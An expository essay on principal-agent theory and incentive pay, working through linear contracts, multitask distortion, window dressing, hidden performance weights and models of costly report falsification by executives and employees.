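# Incentive Pay, Monitoring and Divided Oversight When Agents Can Manipulate Their Performance Measures

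## The contract problem and three ways a performance measure can fail

Incentive pay ties a person's earnings to a measure of what they achieve. Economists study it as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants work done but cannot fully observe what the agent doing it does. The standard example is shareholders and a chief executive, but a client and a lawyer fit equally well. The formal theory took shape in the 1970s, and much research on executive pay, insurance and accounting is now based on it. Its central question is how strongly pay should respond to an imperfect measure.

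Suppose a chief executive's bonus depends on her company's reported annual earnings. She can raise this year's earnings by working harder, or by arranging with a customer to date an early January order in December. Only harder work makes the company more valuable, but shareholders cannot tell from the annual report which she did.

Her choice is a *hidden action*, and economists call the resulting problem *moral hazard*. Reported earnings are the *performance measure*. The *contract* is the rule that turns the measure into pay, and the principal sets it before the agent acts. Two conditions limit what the principal can offer. Under the *participation constraint*, the contract must leave the agent at least as well off as her best alternative job would. Under the *incentive constraint*, the action the principal wants must be the one the agent prefers, given how she is paid.

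### The linear contract

The simplest contract that shows the trade-off is a salary plus a fixed share of results. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives the best share in a few lines.

Let output be x = a + ε, where a is the agent's effort and ε is luck, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². For now output itself is the measure, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. Effort costs her ½ka², which means that each further unit hurts more than the last, and hurts more steeply when k is large. The principal pays a salary s plus a share b of output. This b is the pay-performance sensitivity: at b = 0.1 the agent gains ten cents from every extra dollar. She also dislikes risk, and the theory deducts ½r times the variance of her pay on that account, where r is her risk aversion. Luck enters her pay as bε, so the variance is b²σ², and her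 payoff is

s + ba − ½ka² − ½rb²σ².

The salary arrives whatever she does, so it has no effect on effort. She works until the cost of one more unit, ka, equals the reward for it, b. Hence a = b/k. The principal, who is neutral towards risk, expects to keep (1 − b)a − s. When we add the two payoffs, everything that passes from one party to the other cancels, and the joint surplus is

a − ½ka² − ½rb²σ².

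Both parties want this sum as large as possible, because the salary can divide it in any way they like. Putting in a = b/k and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 1/k − b/k − rbσ² = 0, or

b = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

Suppose k = 1 and r = 2. The table shows what happens as luck plays a larger part.

| Variance of luck (σ²) | Best sensitivity (b) | Effort (a) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
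| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If luck plays no part, the agent should keep every dollar she adds. With σ² = 0.5, the same contract would leave no surplus. She would still work at the ideal level and produce 1, but the effort would cost her 0.5 and the risk another 0.5. Halving b halves her effort and cuts the cost of risk to a quarter. In the formula, r is her aversion to that risk, and k appears because each unit of b increases effort by 1/k. When effort hardly responds, strong incentives expose the agent to risk but add little effort.

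Evidence for the prediction about σ² is weak. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) surveys work on executives, sharecroppers and franchises, and finds that incentives are not reliably weaker in riskier settings and are sometimes stronger. The formula is better read as a description of one cost of incentive pay than as a prediction of what companies do.

Linear contracts are optimal under some assumptions but not others. In the 1970s, James Mirrlees showed that, with normally distributed luck, a principal can do almost as well as if she could observe the agent's effort. She pays a fixed wage and imposes a severe penalty after an extremely bad result, which is very strong evidence of slacking. Nobody writes contracts like that, and Holmström attributes the unrealistic result to the assumption that the agent chooses her effort once and can never adjust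 it. A real salesperson with a monthly target watches her running total. If she has already hit the target, or has no hope of hitting it, she pushes new orders into next month. In a 1987 model that Holmström built with Paul Milgrom, the agent can adjust in this way, and the best contract is linear because one more sale then earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) also arrives at linear pay, but it assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, cannot receive negative pay, and can gamble with output at no cost.

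In the case of the December order, if the chief executive earns a lump sum for passing a target, bringing that one order forward may win her the whole sum. If her pay follows the same straight line in both years, she gains b times the order now and loses the same amount later, so she benefits only if she expects to leave or cares about this year's figure for some other reason. A straight line does much less to deter her from inventing sales outright.

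### Limited liability and information rent

In the model above, the salary s sometimes has to be negative. With σ² = 0.25 and an outside option worth zero, the best contract has the agent pay about 0.11 to take the job. Most employees would refuse or could not afford to pay, and the law often forbids it. *Limited liability* is the rule that pay cannot fall below a floor, usually zero.

An example from Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, shows how much the floor costs the principal. An agent who works on a project, at a cost c, succeeds for certain, while one who shirks succeeds with probability p. The principal pays w after success and nothing after failure. Working is worthwhile for the agent if w − c ≥ pw, so the lowest wage that motivates her is c/(1 − p). After subtracting the cost of working, she keeps pc/(1 − p), which is her *information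 rent*. If c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the wage is 0.2 and half of it is rent. Without the floor, the principal could pay 0.1 for success and fine the agent 0.1 for failure, which would motivate her equally well and leave no rent.

The agent in this example is risk-neutral, but incentives are still expensive because a shirker has probability p of looking like a worker. Anything that helps an idle agent score well on the performance measure raises p, and therefore the agent's rent.

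### Which signals belong in the contract

A principal can often observe more than one performance measure. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed when an additional signal helps, and Steven Shavell independently reached much the same result. Under the *informativeness principle*, a signal y adds value to a contract that already uses x if and only if y provides information about the agent's action, a, that x does not. The signal y has no value exactly when the joint probability density of x and y, given a, can be written as the product g(x, y)h(x, a), so that a appears only in the factor without y.

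In burglary insurance, the size of the loss can be a useless signal. If locks and alarms affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the insurer can learn about the householder's precautions only from whether a break-in occurred. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large the loss.

More surprisingly, a signal can belong in the contract even when the agent cannot influence it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that when the oil price rises, practically every oil company does well, whatever its chief executive did. She cannot move the oil price, but subtracting its effect from her company's results leaves a figure that reflects her effort more closely. Suppose the oil price accounts for half the variance in the table's third row. Removing its effect lowers σ² from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the best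 sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.67 and the joint surplus by a third.

Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing, because the principal can give it a weight so small that the added risk is negligible next to the gain in incentives. This argument assumes that contracts can take any shape. Holmstrom himself noted that an informative signal may not help if the parties consider only, say, linear contracts. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, also observes that a contract using every informative variable would be hopelessly complex, whereas real contracts look simpler and more robust.

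When agents can manipulate their measures, the more serious limitation of Holmstrom's model is that its agent chooses only effort and has no other way to change x or y. A signal that is informative when nobody is paid on it can become much less informative once somebody is. People usually summarize this as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

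### Noise, distortion and manipulation

That slogan covers two different failures and leaves out another. It helps to write the measure as

m = a + d + z + ε

and the value to the principal as a + vd, where v is less than 1. Here a is useful effort, d is real work that the measure credits at more than its worth, z is manipulation, which adds nothing to value, and ε is luck.

*Noise*, ε, is the part of the measure that the executive doesn't control, such as the effect of the oil price on the company's profit. *Distortion* enters through d. A school that rewards teachers for mathematics scores gets more drilling for the mathematics test and less attention to social skills that no test records. The scores are accurate, but teachers put too much of their effort into what is tested. *Manipulation*, z, occurred at the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers faced steep sales goals and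 daily measurement. Some of them opened accounts in customers' names without telling them, and the accounts counted towards bonuses. On the figures that Holmström cites, the accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, against $185 million in penalties and far greater harm to its reputation.

A single measure can fail in all three ways. School test scores depend partly on which children happen to enrol, and they reward teaching to the test. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and some teachers had corrected pupils' answers.

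Other authors classify these failures a little differently. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, use "gaming" to cover diverted effort, performance that is apparent rather than actual, and timing choices made to earn a temporarily high reward. Timing choices can be pure z, as when an agent redates an order, or real transactions on worse terms, as when a discount persuades the customer to buy early.

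The three failures need different remedies. To reduce noise, the principal can filter out outside influences or average over several years. An audit would not help, because the oil windfall really is in the accounts. An audit does not help with distortion either, since the pupils really did learn to pass the test. The principal has to change what she measures or weaken the reward for it, a problem studied in multitask models. Subtracting the oil price would not have prevented the sham accounts, but an audit helps against such manipulation because the auditor can check whether an account holder exists. A bonus that vests late enough will also reflect the drop in next year's figures when a sale has been borrowed from that year. How much manipulation remains depends on how burdensome falsification is for the agent.

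Lowering b is the only remedy that helps with all three failures, but it always reduces effort. With noise, a lower b helps by exposing the agent to less risk, so it has no benefit if she does not mind risk. With distortion and manipulation, it helps by reducing temptation, which benefits the contract even if the agent is risk-neutral. Holmström accordingly finds that b should stay below 1 even for a noiseless measure if the agent can raise the measure through worthless activity. Large companies tend to divide the remedies between board committees, with one setting pay and another overseeing the audit.

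### Cutting research to meet an earnings target

Some actions don't fit clearly into either category. Suppose a company is about to miss its earnings target and the chief executive cancels a research project that would have cost $10 million this year and was worth $12 million to shareholders. The cancellation leaves shareholders $2 million poorer, but it raises this year's earnings by $10 million if the accounting rules deduct research spending immediately.

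Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their company might do, within accounting rules, if a quarter looked likely to fall short. Of these, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% that it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Some 40.4% said it might book revenue now rather than next quarter if the rules allowed either, and 39.1% that it might give customers an incentive to buy early. Only 7.9% said it might alter accounting assumptions. That last figure may be too low, since the survey followed soon after the Enron scandal and an executive may admit to a budget cut more readily than to an accounting choice. Only about one in ten of those approached replied. The respondents ranked the share price and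 their own careers well ahead of bonuses as motives, although *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* links short-sighted research cuts to pay based on earnings.

The cancelled project has features of both distortion and manipulation. The spending really did fall, so an auditor who checks every invoice will find the earnings correct, which points to distortion. But the executive cancelled the project in order to raise reported earnings, and value fell as a result, which looks like manipulation. Accountants call this *real earnings management* and class it with manipulation, which is sensible as long as nobody takes the label to mean that an audit will fix the problem.

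A change in the accounting rule can do more. In 2005 British listed companies moved to international standards, which required them to *capitalise* development costs that met certain conditions, that is, to record them as an asset and spread the cost over later years. If the $10 million above were spread evenly over five years, cancelling the project would add only $2 million to this year's earnings. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) compared 134 companies that had to switch with 141 that went on deducting everything at once. Before the change, both groups cut research spending to reach earnings benchmarks. Afterwards, the switchers kept up their spending and reduced only the reported expense, by capitalising a larger share of it, while the others went on cutting. The switchers' investment also became more efficient, mainly among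 those that had stopped the cuts. The groups were not fully comparable, since companies that kept deducting immediately often did so because their development work was too uncertain to qualify, as in healthcare. Still, the switchers seem to have replaced real cuts in research with accounting adjustments.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), cited by Oswald and colleagues, found that American companies shifted from managing earnings through accounting choices to managing them through real decisions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the penalties for false accounts. A stricter auditor may therefore make a company's accounts more accurate but lead its managers to cut research spending.

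## Measures that reward the wrong effort

A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes lecturers for their publications will mostly get publications. The usual name for this mistake comes from Kerr's (1975) *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. His examples came from politics, war, business and the public sector, according to *Reward Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations. Kerr's (1995) updated version of the article begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often neglecting everything else. This describes both manipulation, which is pretending to do the rewarded activities, and distortion, which is neglecting the unrewarded ones.

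Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that rewarding A while hoping for B can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A police department, for example, may need its officers to also do something close to social work. Economists have asked the narrower question of how strongly pay should reward A when nobody can measure B.

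### When tasks compete for attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests at the expense of creative thinking, so they preferred a fixed wage.

Let a₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and a₂ her effort on creative thinking, which no test measures. One more unit of each is worth B₁ and B₂ to the school. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply the cost of each effort rises, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one becomes when she does more of the other. The best pay-performance sensitivity is then

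b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

With C₁₂ = 0 and B₁ = 1, this is the formula for a single task. The new term in the numerator is the value of the creative teaching she gives up for each extra unit of drilling. She gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂.

Suppose she is risk-neutral, both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, and her cost is ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₁a₂) − a₁ − a₂. The last two terms mean that she likes teaching enough to do some of it for a fixed wage. The formula gives b = 0.5.

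| Sensitivity (b) | Tested effort | Untested effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

At b = 1, the school pays the teacher the full value of what the test measures, and the result is no better than a fixed wage. If the school could measure both kinds of teaching, it would pay 1 for each and the surplus would be 2.67. If creative teaching were worth 2 per unit, the best b would be zero, even with a perfectly accurate test. If it were worth more, the formula would give a negative b, but a teacher can always lower her pupils' scores without effort, so the school could do no better than a fixed wage. When C₁₂ is negative, drilling makes creative teaching easier, and the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

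A more extreme result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The client can check whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care, and careless work is worth nothing to her. He finds the two tasks equally demanding, hour for hour, and does not mind working up to a certain number of hours, so for a fixed wage he works those hours and divides them as the client asks. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he spends every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is the best linear contract here, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

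The result is this extreme because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the contractor. If they were not, a small bonus would reduce his care only a little, as in the teacher's case. The result also depends on his willingness to do some work without a bonus. If he disliked every hour of work, he would do none for a fixed wage.

Commercial building contracts often reward timely completion, but home renovation contracts rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers being better able to specify and check quality. They acknowledge that it could also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

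Their evidence from fast food is more striking. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. After royalties, franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, whereas managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit bonus. In the theory, the difference comes from who owns the outlet. A franchisee who neglects the premises or the customers' goodwill loses money when she sells the outlet, so strong rewards for current sales are safe. A salaried manager with the same rewards could run the outlet down at the company's expense. Researchers had documented this pattern before the model appeared, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

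An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Many factories that pay by the piece inspect quality closely. An employer with two workers can give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. In the model, this is better than giving both workers a mixture, even if the workers are identical. A school could in principle have different teachers for drills and for discussion, but a chief executive's work is harder to divide.

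### The direction of a measure

Most measures credit many activities at once, in proportions that differ from their value to the principal. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out the loss from this mismatch in 1994, and Baker did so in related models in 1992 and 2002. The loss depends on the angle between two vectors, one listing how much each activity raises the measure and the other how much each activity benefits the principal.

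The agent chooses efforts a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each unit of effort i adds fᵢ to the value the principal receives and gᵢ to the performance measure. Total value is therefore f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, and the measure is g·a. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so work on one task doesn't make another harder. The agent is risk-neutral, and the principal can set any salary s, including a negative one.

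The agent maximises s + b(g·a) − ½|a|², and her best choice is

a = bg.

The measure alone therefore fixes the proportions in which she divides her effort, and b determines only how much she does in total. As with a single task, the best b maximises the joint surplus, which is now

f·a − ½|a|² = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = f·g/|g|²,

and putting this back gives a surplus of ½(f·g)²/|g|². By the geometric definition of the product, f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The surplus is therefore

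½|f|²cos²θ.

If the principal could dictate effort, she would choose a = f and obtain a surplus of ½|f|². The contract achieves a fraction cos²θ of that surplus. Feltham and Xie call a small angle *congruity*.

If two tasks are equally valuable but the measure captures only the first, then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). In this case b = 1 and the agent chooses (1, 0). She produces value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5 out of a possible 1. The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, so cos²θ = 0.5.

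The scale of the measure has no effect. If a school marks a test out of 1,000 instead of 100, it can pay a tenth as much per mark and nothing else changes. A perfectly congruent measure has to credit activities in proportion to their value, but it doesn't have to record them in dollars.

The measure in this example omits half of what matters, yet b is still 1, so distortion alone does not call for weak incentives. The teacher's pay had to be weak because drilling made creative teaching harder, whereas here neither task makes the other harder. If we swap the vectors so that f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the measure gives a worthless activity the same weight as a useful one. Now b falls to 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. The angle between the vectors and the share of surplus lost are unchanged, but the principal lowers b because part of each payment now rewards worthless effort.

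With a risk-averse agent and noise of variance σ², the best sensitivity becomes f·g/(|g|² + rσ²) and the surplus becomes ½(f·g)²/(|g|² + rσ²). A principal may have to choose between a precise measure that rewards the wrong mix of effort and a noisy one that rewards the right mix. For f = (1, 1), a noiseless measure (1, 0) gives a surplus of 0.5. A noisy measure (1, 1) gives 2/(2 + rσ²), which is higher if rσ² is below 2. This is one argument for paying executives in shares, whose price reflects a lot of luck, rather than according to a precise but narrow measure.

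Adding a measure helps only if it lets the principal bring the agent's effort closer to f. With two measures, g₁ and g₂, paid at separate rates b₁ and b₂, the agent's effort is b₁g₁ + b₂g₂, and the principal chooses the rates that bring it closest to f. Suppose three tasks are equally valuable, so that f = (1, 1, 1) and the ideal surplus is 1.5. The measure (1, 0, 0) alone yields a surplus of 0.5, and adding (0, 1, 0) raises this to 1. Adding (2, 0, 0) instead would not raise the surplus, because it rewards the same task as the first measure. Nor would adding (0, 1, −1), which rises when the agent moves effort from the third task to the equally valuable second task. A second measure of the same task can still be useful if both are noisy, because an average is more accurate.

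Even a badly aligned measure can help if the principal gives it a negative weight. With f = (1, 1) and measures (1, 0) and (1, −1), paying 2 for the first and −1 for the second leads the agent to choose (1, 1). This requires the principal to be free to set the weights. If the weights in a composite score are fixed, adding an indicator can reduce the surplus. For example, if f = (1, 1, 0) and the score already rewards (1, 1, 0), adding an indicator for the worthless third task changes the score to (1, 1, 1), and the surplus falls from 1 to 0.67.

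### Window dressing as a task

To illustrate how tests distort teaching, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina whom officials caught in 1989 after she gave her pupils test answers. Giving out answers is really manipulation, but the same mathematics applies if we count cheating as another task. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a wasteful way of raising a noiseless measure can weaken the best incentives exactly as much as noise would.

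Göx and Michaeli (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion, Incentive Contracting, and Performance Manipulation*, develop this idea for a chief executive who can do real work, a, or dress up the accounts, z. Reported earnings are

m = qa + tz + ε,

where q and t are the productivities of the two activities. Both have the same quadratic cost, ½ca² and ½cz². Window dressing adds nothing to value, and a fraction α of what it adds to earnings later comes out of the company's cash. At α = 0 it affects only the accounts, while at α = 1 each dollar of inflated earnings costs the company a dollar.

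The executive's best choices are a = bq/c and z = bt/c. Dividing one by the other gives

z/a = t/q.

We call this ratio ρ. If window dressing is half as productive as real work, she does half a unit of it for every unit of real work, whether her bonus is large or small. Lowering b reduces both in the same proportion.

The best b follows from the congruity formula. A unit of each activity is worth f = (q, −αt) to the company and raises the measure by g = (q, t), so

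b = (1 − αρ²)/(1 + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5, the best sensitivity is 0.8 if window dressing leaves cash unaffected and 0.6 if the inflated earnings fully reverse. With ρ = 1, these figures fall to 0.5 and zero. The company loses even when α = 0, because it has to compensate the executive for the burden of window dressing. Inducing a given amount of real work costs 1 + ρ² times as much as it would if she could not manipulate the accounts, or 25% more at ρ = 0.5.

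The ratio is constant because both costs are assumed to be quadratic. If window dressing had a fixed cost, such as the risk of involving an accountant, a small enough bonus would eliminate it. The ratio changes in an extension with internal controls, where controls of strength e reduce window dressing to bt/c − e without affecting real work. The company's best choice of e is proportional to αt and does not depend on b. The executive bears the same cost as before but achieves less window dressing, so the company benefits only by avoiding damage and should buy no controls if α = 0.

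Göx and Michaeli mainly study whether the company should tell the executive how productive her efforts are. Suppose some feature of the company, such as its reporting system, affects both q and t, and neither side knows its value in advance. An informed executive works harder when real work is more productive, but she also dresses up the accounts more when that is easier. The company should reveal everything if the feature affects real work more than window dressing, and nothing if it affects window dressing much more. Partial disclosure is never strictly better than both full disclosure and no disclosure.

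The paper finds that the company always prefers full disclosure when inflated earnings fully reverse (α = 1), and describes this as surprising. The result depends on the assumption that the productivities q and t both start at 1 and rise with the hidden feature. Under that assumption, incentive pay is worthwhile at α = 1 only if real work benefits more from the feature than window dressing does, and in that case disclosure helps anyway.

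### Keeping the weights hidden

A principal can also leave the agent uncertain about the contract. Examiners do this when they conceal the questions so that students have to revise the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended this approach for civil service tests in 1830. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the formula behind its law school rankings. Some schools then admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, or created jobs for their graduates to raise the employment figure.

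Ederer and colleagues ask when the benefits of keeping the weights secret outweigh the drawbacks. Their agent has two tasks and finds one easier than the other, but only she knows which. One more unit of effort on the harder task burdens her λ times as much as one more unit on the easier task. The principal wants balanced effort because her benefit depends more on whichever task receives less.

Published linear rates cannot achieve this balance. To make an agent willing to work on both tasks, the principal has to pay λ times as much for the one she finds harder. But a contract that does this for one type of agent pays the other type extra for the task she already finds easier, so she will choose that contract and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of linear contracts induces both types to work on both tasks, even if λ is only slightly above 1.

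Suppose instead that the principal commits to a coin toss, and the agent learns the result only after she has worked. In the simplest version, the selected task pays 1 per unit and the other pays nothing. If the agent has neglected a task, she will be poor when the coin selects it, and a risk-averse person values an extra dollar most when she is poor. She therefore insures herself by working on both. With λ = 1.2, the model's formulas imply that an agent with risk aversion r = 2 puts 0.26 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. At r = 1 the split is 0.31 to 0.12, and below about r = 0.4 she ignores the harder task.

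The principal has to pay the agent for bearing two kinds of risk. The first comes from the coin toss, and it shrinks as she divides her effort more evenly between the tasks. The second arises because her pay depends on only one measure, so errors in the two measures no longer offset each other. If the errors are independent, paying the full rate on one measure exposes her to twice the variance of paying half the rate on both. The principal can reduce the second risk by also paying something for the task that the coin does not select, but this gives the agent less reason to balance her effort.

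Published weights are better when the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, because she can set the right rates. They are also better if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal cares less about balance than the agent cares about avoiding the harder task. Hidden weights are better when the agent's private preference is slight, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise. They are also better when the errors in the two measures are nearly identical, because spreading pay over both would then provide little insurance. In each of these limiting cases, hiding the weights lets the principal do almost as well as if she knew the agent's preference.

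The comparison covers only contracts in which pay is linear in the measures after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough published contract could beat the coin toss, but they doubt that agents would understand it. Both tasks in their model are useful to the principal, so she gains when the agent spreads effort across them. But an executive who can alter the accounts may respond to hidden weights by inflating every measure.

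## Pay contracts when reports can be falsified at a cost

If executives could inflate their reports freely, a company would gain nothing by paying for a high one. In practice, an executive who falsifies a report has to find a customer willing to sign a side letter, keep the paperwork consistent, and risk dismissal or prosecution. Economic models combine these burdens into a single cost that she bears herself and that grows with the amount she falsifies. How quickly this cost grows determines how closely the company can tie her pay to her report.

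### A report that is part work and part invention

Suppose the company sees only a report, a + m. As before, a is real effort, and each unit adds a dollar of value. The letter m now stands for the amount of falsification, which adds nothing. Effort costs the executive ½a² and falsification costs her ½km², so k now measures how hard the accounts are to falsify. She is risk-neutral and receives a salary s plus b times the report, so her payoff is

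s + b(a + m) − ½a² − ½km².

She increases each activity until one more unit costs her as much as it pays, which gives

a = b and m = b/k.

The salary can again be negative, so the company chooses b to maximise the joint surplus, a − ½a² − ½km². With her choices put in, this becomes b − ½b²(1 + 1/k), and the best sensitivity is

b = k/(1 + k).

| Difficulty of falsifying (k) | Best sensitivity (b) | Effort (a) | Falsification (m) | Cost of falsifying | Joint surplus |
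|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Impossible to falsify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The report equals 1 in every row, whether the executive fabricated four-fifths of it or none. The company can tell these cases apart only because it knows k.

At k = 1, the company knows that half the report is invented, yet it still pays for the falsification. It pays 0.5 on the report and sets the salary at −0.25, so the executive receives 0.25, which just covers her costs of 0.125 for working and 0.125 for falsifying. Both sides would be better off if she reported honestly and they shared the 0.125 saved. But the company cannot see whether she falsifies, and at b = 0.5 she gains by doing so. The company can reduce this waste only by lowering b, which also reduces her effort.

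The amount the executive spends on falsification is a poor measure of the total loss it causes. That amount is the same at k = 0.25 as at k = 4, but the surplus is four times larger at k = 4. When the accounts are very easy to falsify, the company hardly ties her pay to the report, and most of the loss comes from work she no longer does. Paying her the full value of her report would be even worse. With b = 1 and k = 1, she would produce 1 at a cost of 0.5 for the work and 0.5 for the falsification, leaving no surplus.

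### Inflation that everyone expects

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price may sacrifice good investments to inflate earnings, even though they cannot systematically fool investors. Many economists in the 1980s had doubted this because they saw no reason for managers to make that sacrifice if investors would not be fooled.

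In this model, managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by cutting back on service to customers. Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing. The first dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by 1 + i dollars, where i is the discount rate, so it does no harm. Each further dollar reduces them by more, because the company gives up better and better investments. Managers care about long-run earnings, but they also expect to sell a fraction p of their shares at the current price, because they might need the money or a takeover might force them to sell.

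Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. If earnings come in a dollar higher than expected, they raise their forecast for every future year by w dollars, which adds w/i to the share price. Managers therefore go on borrowing until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

(1 + i)/(1 − p) × (1 + pw/i).

If the discount rate is 10%, managers expect to sell a tenth of their shares, and w = 0.2, this comes to $1.47. So the managers reject an investment that returns 40%, even though the company's capital costs 10%.

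Investors anticipate this and subtract the expected borrowing from reported earnings, so the price is right on average. Managers still have a reason to borrow, because if they stopped, investors would go on subtracting and an honest company would look weaker than it is. If investors trusted the figures, managers would have a reason to inflate them. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual trust but neither can rely on it.

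The weight w depends on how well current earnings predict later ones. Investors can learn little from a young biotechnology company's earnings about a drug it has yet to develop, so its managers gain little by inflating those earnings. Managers of a mature company, whose earnings change slowly and persistently, gain more. Stein therefore argues that the stock market success of loss-making start-ups does not show that investors' attention to earnings is harmless.

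He also rejects Michael Jensen's inference that, because share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, managers have no reason to hold back. Prices would also rise if managers were turning down many worthwhile projects and approving only those with very high returns, because news of an approved project would then be especially good.

Stein's own evidence is a single case. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to finance young technology companies. Those companies' losses did not appear in Analog's earnings until 1985, when a new accounting standard required Analog to include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. The timing of the drop fits the accounting change, though Analog may have cut back for another reason.

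Stein takes managers' interest in the share price as given. In *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, Goldman and Slezak (2006) ask how much of that interest a company should create. They call stock pay a "double-edged sword" because it induces managers to work but also to divert the company's resources into misrepresenting its performance. As in Göx and Michaeli's model of window dressing, the loss of these resources calls for a lower b than if falsification affected only the accounts.

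### Contracts that keep reports honest

A company could also look for a contract under which no one gains from falsification. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) presents an early model of this kind, which does not involve effort. One party has an uncertain income and dislikes risk, while the other has a certain income and does not mind risk. They would like to share the first party's risk, but that party can falsify the outcome at a cost.

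A contract's slope is the change in the payment when the reported outcome changes by a dollar, so it is also the reward for misreporting by a dollar. If each falsified dollar costs 30 cents, a contract whose slope never exceeds 0.3 gives no reason to lie, though it may share less risk than the parties would like. For a broad class of falsification costs, Lacker and Weinberg find that the best honest contract pays a fixed amount over a range of low outcomes and, above that range, an amount that rises by less than a dollar for each additional dollar of outcome. The best contract overall may involve some falsification, but Lacker and Weinberg also show that it never does so at the highest outcomes.

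Pay can rise with reported performance without causing falsification only if even the first dollar of falsification costs something. In the a + m model it costs almost nothing, because the cost ½km² is flat at m = 0, so any positive b leads to some falsification. Suppose we add a charge of c per unit, so that falsifying costs cm + ½km². The executive now reports honestly as long as b is no higher than c. The best b is the larger of c and k/(1 + k). At k = 1 and c = 0.6, the company sets b = 0.6, and the surplus is 0.42 with no falsification. If c is only 0.3, the company sets b = 0.5 and accepts 0.2 units of falsification. Lowering b to 0.3 would eliminate the falsification but reduce the surplus from 0.295 to 0.255.

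Preventing all falsification can also be expensive because it can leave the agent a large information rent. *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) studies an agent who privately observes a fact that matters to the principal, such as how difficult a job is, and can misrepresent it at a cost. When misrepresentation costs nothing, this is the usual case of private information, and when it is prohibitively expensive, the principal in effect observes the fact herself. Between these extremes, contracts can prevent all falsification, but Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare find that allowing some can reduce the agent's rent.

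### A bonus on profit that only the manager sees

Lacker and Weinberg's model is about sharing risk, but a company also wants its chief executive to work. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, combine the problem of motivating work with that of falsified reports. A manager chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes high profits more likely but not certain. She then learns the true profit x, which the owner learns too late to affect her pay. She reports R, at a personal cost g(R − x) that starts out flat and becomes steeper, and receives a wage and a bonus B(R). She also holds a fixed share of the company and cannot afford to buy all of it. Both sides are risk-neutral.

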